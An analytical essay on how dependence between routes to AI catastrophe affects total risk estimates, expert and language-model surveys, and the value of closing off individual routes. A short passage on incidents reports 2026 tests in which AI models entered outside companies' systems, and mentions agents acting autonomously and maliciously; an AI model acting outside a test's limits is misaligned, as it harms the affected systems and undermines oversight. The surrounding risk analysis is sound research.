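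Adding the two figures is correct if each world with a catastrophe counts towards only one of the two categories. The independence formula then doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to chances of coming first.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on the four-layer argument of Cappelen and colleagues, Dung proposes estimating both a lower and an upper bound on the risk. For the lower bound, he lists "destruction stories", the ways in which AI could end in catastrophe, and adds their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones not occurring. The sum is a lower bound because any story missing from the list would add to the risk. Cappelen and colleagues instead multiply the conditional chances that each survival story fails, which gives an upper bound because any missing survival story would lower the risk.

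Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which each would stop any other that tried to take control. Humanity survives, although nobody oversees these systems in any normal sense. Dung argues that adding a catch-all story for everything else doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

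Conditioning matters for both lower bounds and survival stories. If five routes each have a 50% probability in bad worlds, which make up 20% of all worlds, and zero probability in good worlds, the first route adds 10 percentage points to the lower bound. The second adds 5 points from worlds that escaped the first, and the rest add 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6, for a total of 19.4%. Adding the unconditional probabilities instead gives 50%, which is too high to be a lower bound. In the earlier survival example of competent and incompetent worlds, the chance that all four layers fail was 32.8%, but multiplying the unconditional probabilities gave 6.25%.

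A forecaster who made both mistakes would have a lower bound of 50% and an upper bound of 6.25%. Dung suggests using such conflicts as a test, since at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The test is well suited to catching this error because ignoring positive dependence raises the lower bound and reduces the upper bound. It can miss milder cases, where both bounds are wrong but haven't crossed. It would also miss a forecaster's optimism or pessimism, which can shift both bounds in the same direction.

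Sienicki and Sienicki, in a paper dated 8 October 2026, deliberately leave open how to combine their four pathway scores. They use an unspecified function, Φ, which they call a placeholder. Specifying it would require compatible definitions of the scores and an explicit treatment of overlap and dependence, and they provide neither. If the four scores were probabilities of 10% each, Φ would have to lie between 10% and 40%, and would equal 34.4% under independence. These limits don't apply to the actual scores, which are uncalibrated.

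They are more definite about what happens after a catastrophe. They distinguish three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) and point out that the chances of avoiding each can be multiplied only if the outcomes are independent given the catastrophe. If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding each one, multiplication gives a 51% chance of avoiding all three, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If the initial catastrophe has a 10% probability, the probability that it occurs and leads to at least one of these outcomes is then between 2% and 6%. Forecasters who estimate the routes carefully can still assume independence at this later stage without saying so.

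### Surveys of routes and surveys of totals

A survey could show what experts believe about dependence if it collected the same people's probabilities for each route and for at least one catastrophe by any route, using one definition of catastrophe and one time period. Recent surveys of AI risk mostly include only the route probabilities or only the overall one.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports estimates of the total probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, made in February 2026 by 59 people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey also asked whether particular dangers deserved more resources, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on AI-enabled takeovers by people. This preference doesn't show that they thought such takeovers were likely, since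 a neglected danger can deserve more resources even if it is improbable.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 separate AI risks. Of these, 18 received a probability of 10% or more for catastrophic harm. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the estimates cover 2025 to 2030 and assume that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

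If eighteen independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The list is also poorly suited to this calculation because its categories overlap so much. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe risks, but competitive dynamics are a shared cause that acts through other dangers, and a weapon built with a dangerous capability could count under both dangerous capabilities and weaponization. The 85% would therefore mostly reflect how the researchers divided the subject.

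Neither survey can be used to supply the estimates missing from the other, because their respondents differ and a $100 billion loss by 2030 is a very different event from human extinction by 2100.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from a few years earlier, avoided the problem of overlap by asking 75 researchers to assume that an existential catastrophe from AI had occurred and to divide 100% between five scenarios and an "other" category. The respondents judged the scenarios roughly equally likely. But their answers are shares of an assumed catastrophe, not the probability of each route. If total risk were 12%, each of six equal shares would be 2%. Those shares would fit six routes that each have a 2% probability and never coincide, or six routes that each have a 12% probability and always occur together, if respondents divided the responsibility equally.

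*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament, the closest thing to a survey that collected estimates for both separate causes and the total. It covered all global dangers, not just routes through AI. Its generalists, "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their medians were 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 0.05% for causes unrelated to human activity. These add up to just under 8%, but their median for the total was 9.05%.

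Dependence between the five dangers cannot make the total larger than their sum. A larger total could arise because the superforecasters allowed for other dangers, such as a war without nuclear weapons, or because medians don't combine like probabilities. For example, if three forecasters each give 30% to a different one of three dangers and zero to the other two, every forecaster has a total of 30%, yet the median for each danger is zero. The median total is then 30% and the sum of the medians is zero, though no forecaster has made a mistake.

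In the 2008 survey in Aird's database, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Their medians for seven separate dangers, including 5% for superintelligent AI and 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, add up to only 13.6%.

If every respondent's answers are consistent, the average total must lie between the largest average route probability and the sum of those averages. But an average total below the independence figure wouldn't show that anyone believed the routes were dependent. If half of the respondents gave each of five independent routes 1% and the other half gave each 19%, the average total would be 35.0%, not the 41% calculated from the 10% averages. As in the earlier example of a shared unknown probability, no one needs to believe in dependence for this gap to appear. It would come entirely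 from disagreement between the respondents. To test beliefs about dependence, an analyst needs each person's set of answers.

### Dependence between forecasters

Forecasters can also depend on one another, which is separate from dependence between routes. For example, two people who copy the same estimate may both think the routes are independent. Agreement between forecasters affects how much confidence their average deserves, but doesn't show which routes occur together.

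For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

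Kauk warns that the models' answers "are not independent judgments". They probably reflect developers' alignment choices and training data that includes published polls of experts. In their short explanations, 18% of answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. The closer agreement could reflect better knowledge or just more shared training data.

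A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters. If n equally uncertain estimates have errors with pairwise correlation r, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. For 241 models, that is about ten independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1 and two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation between the models' errors, since nobody knows the right answer, and the narrow spread of their answers is not evidence that the correlation is low.

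The models also had to choose one primary cause from four, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI, while about 0% named malicious use. Kauk's prompt stated that the causes can interact and asked for the most important one, so a world where several causes contribute would count towards only one of them. The models' answers therefore don't imply that malicious use is impossible.

Human forecasters influence one another too. Aird noted that many of the people in his database had probably seen or discussed one another's estimates. A commenter on the 2026 survey of safety leaders objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and asked them to read memos promoting some of the same conclusions. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study. The Delphi method normally shows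 experts the group's answers and lets them revise their own, so some convergence is part of the design.

Discussion doesn't always lead forecasters to agree. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The two groups disagreed most about the long-run threat from AI.

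Public figures' estimates give little information about dependence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Each is a single total, not broken down by route, and the article notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

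### What incidents reveal about shared causes

Observed failures could in principle supply the evidence about dependence that estimates lack. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests by the same contractor, Irregular. If a weakness in Irregular's methods contributed to both incidents, the two competing developers shared a point of failure, and treating their safeguards as independent would be a mistake.

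This is dependence between developers in one kind of failure, in which an AI system acts outside the limits of a test. Such a failure could be an early step towards a takeover or a large cyberattack. The dependence doesn't show that a pathogen release is more likely in worlds where a takeover is more likely, because neither incident tested the safeguards against a pathogen release. It would be evidence of a cause shared between routes if the same weakness also spoiled tests of whether models help people make weapons.

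Suppose a takeover could start at any of five developers, and each has a 2.1% chance of letting it happen. If the developers are independent, the probability of a takeover by this route is 10%. If a shared contractor makes them all fail together or not at all, the probability is 2.1%, provided that sharing the contractor doesn't make each developer more likely to fail. If sharing it raises each developer's chance to 12%, the probability is also 12%. Dependence among the developers changes the probability of the takeover route, but it doesn't determine how that route overlaps with the pathogen or regime routes.

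Axios reports that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in some cases, but also that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. These incidents are therefore evidence about early steps toward a catastrophe, and any pattern in them might not carry over to catastrophes themselves.

A useful record would track failures relevant to different routes at the same developers over the same periods. Suppose 40 yearly reviews of developers included 10 that found a failure to contain a model and 10 that found a failure to block dangerous misuse. If the failures were independent, we would expect two or three reviews to find both, so six would suggest a shared cause. But it could also mean that some developers look harder for problems of every kind and report more of them. Analysts would have to distinguish these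 developers from careless ones before drawing conclusions about the routes.

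## How dependence changes what reduces the total

A measure against one route lowers the total risk only by preventing catastrophes in worlds where no other route would have caused one. If a pathogen release and an AI takeover would both have happened, preventing the release still leaves the takeover. How much a measure lowers the total risk therefore depends on how the routes overlap as well as on how likely its target is.

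### What removing one route achieves

Let T be the total risk from all the routes, and T₋ᵢ the total risk after someone closes off route i and leaves the others as they were. The worlds that count towards T but not towards T₋ᵢ are those where route i occurs alone, so

T − T₋ᵢ = P(route i occurs and no other route does).

In the five-route example, closing off the pathogen route lowers total risk by 10 points if no two routes can occur together. If the routes are independent, it lowers the total by 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6 points. The two-world model has a 20% chance of a bad world, where each route has a 50% chance of occurring, and its good worlds are safe. In that model, closing off the pathogen route lowers the total by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5⁴, or 0.6 points, because nearly every world with a pathogen release also has another catastrophe. If all five routes always occur together, closing off one does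 not lower the total.

The gain grows as more routes close.

| Route closed off | Never together | Independent | Two worlds | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 points | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All five | 50 | 41.0 | 19.4 | 10 |

Closing routes has increasing returns, unlike most kinds of spending. Each closure reduces the total risk by more than the one before, because fewer routes remain that could cause a catastrophe anyway. In the two-world model, closing three of the five routes removes less than a quarter of the total risk.

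Assessing programmes one at a time is therefore misleading. Suppose five funders each consider closing a different route and assume that the other four will stay open. Each expects to reduce the total by 0.6 points, which adds up to about 3 points, but together the programmes would remove all 19.4 points.

### Larger routes and Ord's appendix

In Appendix D of *The Precipice*, Ord writes that when risks are combined, a larger risk matters disproportionately more than a smaller one, and that this imbalance grows as the risks become more correlated.

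When routes are independent, closing off route i reduces the total risk by pᵢ multiplied by the chance of avoiding every other route. This equals the odds of route i, pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), multiplied by the chance of avoiding all the routes. That chance is the same whichever route is closed, so the reductions are proportional to the odds. For example, two independent risks of 50% and 20% have odds of 1 and 0.25 and a total risk of 60%. Closing the larger one lowers the total to 20%, while closing the smaller one lowers it to 50%. The first reduction is four times the second, although the larger risk is only two and a half times as likely.

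The effect of correlation is easiest to see with the four unequal routes from earlier sections. The two-world column is based on a 25% chance of a bad world, and all the risk falls in that world.

| Route closed off | Never together | Independent | Two worlds | Maximal positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 points | 16.8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
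| 2% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The 20% route is twice as likely as the 10% route, but closing it reduces the total 2.25 times as much if the routes are independent and six times as much in the two-world model. Under maximal positive dependence, only closing the 20% route reduces the total, and it does so by 10 percentage points rather than 20 because the 10% route remains.

Ord also notes that the effect is slight when every risk is close to zero, and his own estimates are small enough for this to apply. If the dangers in his table were independent, eliminating the risk from unaligned AI (1 in 10) would lower the total by about 9.1 percentage points, and eliminating engineered pandemics (1 in 30) would lower it by about 2.8. The first reduction is 3.2 times the second, compared with a ratio of 3 between the estimates themselves.

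Ord proposes dividing resources between risks by a principle of proportionality, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the ideal global portfolio funds each "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". This is clear only if the contributions add up to the total. If a route's contribution means its probability, the 20% route gets 54% of the budget. If it means how much closing the route would reduce total risk, the share is 58% under independence, 80% in the two-world model and 100% under maximal positive dependence. The 100% share is also a poor guide to spending a large budget, because once the largest route's probability has fallen to 10%, it equals the next one's, and total risk can't fall further unless both do.

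### How people divide a budget between risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to split a fixed budget between several independent risks and tested whether people come close to it. In their model, each risk i has a baseline chance of survival, sᵢ, and an *addressability*, aᵢ, which is how much each unit of money raises that chance. The best split maximises the product of the survival chances.

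The best split depends on the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, which the paper calls complacency. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio matches the next lowest, then to both risks, and so on until the budget runs out. A risk with a low chance of survival therefore deserves more money than an equally addressable risk with a high one. In the paper's example, two catastrophes have survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

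The experiments put people in charge of an imaginary organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce it, then divided the money to minimise the probability of any disaster happening. Each person completed 6 of 120 randomly generated problems. In the first experiment, in November 2023, 783 of 1,199 Americans recruited online passed an attention check and finished.

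Participants spread the money too evenly. The paper measures evenness by entropy, which for three risks runs from 0 when all the money goes to one risk to about 1.10 when each gets an equal share. The best splits averaged 0.83, and the participants' splits averaged 1.03. Participants also gave too little weight to the chance of survival. The paper fitted a simple rule to their choices and to the ideal ones, with one weight for survival chances and another for addressability. Participants' weight on addressability was about 80% of the ideal, while their weight on survival was only 27% of the ideal. If they had simply added survival chances instead of multiplying them, they would have spent everything on the most addressable risk, but their choices didn't fit that pattern.

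A second experiment, in January 2024, tested whether a different presentation would help people split the money better. One group of 797 saw how much the money would raise the chance of *avoiding* each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is nearly all they needed to find the best split. Neither group did better. The factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions.

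The paper reports no significant difference in average allocations between the presentations, but its *t*-test could not have found one, because the three shares always add up to the whole budget and so average a third in every condition. The close correlation between the groups' choices on each problem, at 0.83 to 0.90, is better evidence that people chose similarly across presentations. If anything, the new presentations made people worse at the task. The correlation between their choices and the best ones fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

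These results measure how far people's splits were from the best one, not how much the error lowers the chance of survival. Suppose three independent risks have survival chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, and spending the whole budget on any one of them would add 20 percentage points to its survival chance. The chance of surviving all three starts at 21%. The best split puts three-quarters of the money on the first risk and a quarter on the second, which raises the chance to 29.6%. Equal shares raise it to 29.0%, so a very different split loses only 0.6 points.

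Elga and colleagues list other limits. The participants were members of the public, not policymakers. The problems also assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, which would favour spreading the money more widely. They suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe occurs, because comparing projects one by one hides how they interact. This is even more useful when routes are dependent, because a project's value can then be anything from the full probability of its route to nothing.

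### Small risks, and why dependence matters even then

On the EA Forum, a commenter called Vasco questioned how far the result applies to real existential risks. In one of the paper's sample problems, the disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. Vasco argued that if every risk is at most 10%, the gain from reducing several risks is roughly the sum of the separate reductions, so money should go wherever it reduces risk most per dollar.

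Elga agreed that the difference is modest for such risks. If the chance of surviving one risk is 90% and the chance of surviving another is 99%, a small increase in the first chance raises overall survival by 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the gain is about 24% larger.

Vasco's approximation is good for ranking independent risks, but its estimate of the gain from closing one becomes less accurate as the list grows. With twenty independent routes at 10% each, closing any one lowers total risk by only 1.4 points. The ranking is unaffected because the value of closing each route falls equally.

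Dependence also changes the ranking. Suppose two routes have probabilities of 10% and 5%, both within Vasco's limit. If they are independent, a small reduction in the larger probability is worth about 6% more than the same reduction in the smaller. Now suppose bad worlds have a probability of 12.5% and good worlds are safe. In a bad world the routes have probabilities of 80% and 40%, so the chances of surviving them are 20% and 60%, and reducing the larger probability is worth three times as much as reducing the smaller by the same amount. The rule that Elga and colleagues derived still works if good worlds are safe, provided the analyst enters each route's survival chance in bad worlds, which can be much lower than its overall survival chance.

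People also seem to misjudge small risks when they face them repeatedly. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of an "extinction" that wiped out their accumulated bonus and stopped them from earning more. Each £0.02 they invested halved the risk in that round. The first £0.02 removed 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk, yet participants overinvested in reducing the small risks.

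### Acting on the shared cause

In the two-world model, total risk starts at 19.4%. Some measures make bad worlds rarer, such as an agreement that keeps competition between developers from turning fierce. Others make each route less likely within bad worlds, such as improving every safeguard developers would use under fierce competition. Halving the chance of a bad world lowers total risk to 9.7%, while halving each route's risk within bad worlds lowers it only to 15.3%, even though both changes cut every route's overall probability from 10% to 5%.

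The difference comes from redundancy. The total counts a bad world only once however many of its routes lead to catastrophe, and with five routes at 50% each, an average of two and a half do. If developers halve each route's risk to 25%, at least one still leads to catastrophe about 76% of the time. Preventing the world from turning bad avoids all five at once. To reach 9.7% by making bad worlds safer, developers would have to cut each route's risk there by about three-quarters, to about 12%.

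With a single route there is no redundancy, so the two approaches are equally good. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at 10%. He bases this on an about 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of the future. Halving either figure would reduce the risk to 5%.

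The advantage of acting on the shared cause shrinks if good worlds are only fairly safe. The last column of the table uses the earlier figures of 2% per route in good worlds and 42% in bad ones.

| Measure | Total risk, good worlds safe | Total risk, good worlds fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| Close off one route | 18.8% | 23.9% |
| Halve each route's risk in bad worlds | 15.3% | 21.5% |
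| Halve each route's risk in all worlds | 15.3% | 17.8% |
| Halve the chance of a bad world | 9.7% | 18.0% |

When good worlds also have some risk, turning a bad world into a good one still leaves a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. Halving every route's risk in all worlds then reduces the total slightly more than halving the chance of a bad world. Closing off a single route also reduces the total more, by 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.6. About 1.5 of those 2.4 points come from good worlds, where a catastrophe by that route would usually have been the only one.

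Ord applies similar reasoning to war between great powers. Wiblin and colleagues report his estimate that it effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, much more than all natural risks combined. His table has no entry for war except nuclear war, at 1 in 1,000, so most of that percentage point must come from other dangers that war makes worse. Adding it to the table would count those dangers twice. It is better understood as the amount the total would fall if such wars could not happen, which is how to value any shared cause.

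### Cost, doubt and side effects

In the two-world model with safe good worlds, lowering the chance of a bad world from 20% to about 19.4% reduces the total probability as much as closing off the pathogen route completely. A very small effect on competition or oversight could therefore justify spending as much as a large programme against one route would cost. But small effects on something as broad as competition between countries are hard to achieve deliberately and even harder to detect. A laboratory can check whether its model refuses requests for dangerous help, and a DNA supplier can send itself test orders, but nobody can observe that the chance of a bad world has fallen by half a percentage point.

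A measure may also target a cause that the routes don't share. Suppose the same money could either close off the pathogen route or reduce the chance of a bad world by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. If the two-world model is right, closing off the pathogen route lowers total risk by 0.6 percentage points, and making a bad world less likely lowers it by 4.8. If the routes are in fact independent, closing off the pathogen route lowers total risk by 6.6 points, and the broader measure might achieve nothing. If it does achieve nothing in that case, it is the better choice only for someone more than about 61% confident in the two-world model. Positive dependence between the routes isn't enough to support that confidence, because it could come from a different cause. If rapid progress in AI makes both competition and every route more likely, an agreement that softens competition but leaves the pace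 of progress unchanged may help very little.

If bad worlds are those where AI is very hard to align, no policy can make them rarer. Research can find methods that make takeover less likely in these worlds, but the gain is limited because other routes could still cause a catastrophe, and the research would do little to block the pathogen route. Research can also reveal whether we are in a bad world, which is useful if people respond, for instance by delaying the most dangerous systems.

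A measure that makes bad worlds rarer can also create a route to catastrophe in good ones. Suppose governments prevent a race by placing the most capable AI under central control, and this halves the chance of a bad world but makes a permanent regime possible in worlds that would otherwise have been safe. If the regime has a 5% chance in good worlds, total risk falls to 14.2% instead of 9.7%, so the side effect cancels nearly half the benefit. If the chance is above about 11%, total risk is higher than before the policy. The same extra danger in bad worlds would add little to total risk, because nearly all of them have a catastrophe anyway. An analyst who checks a policy's side effects only in the dangerous scenarios that motivated it will miss most of the harm.
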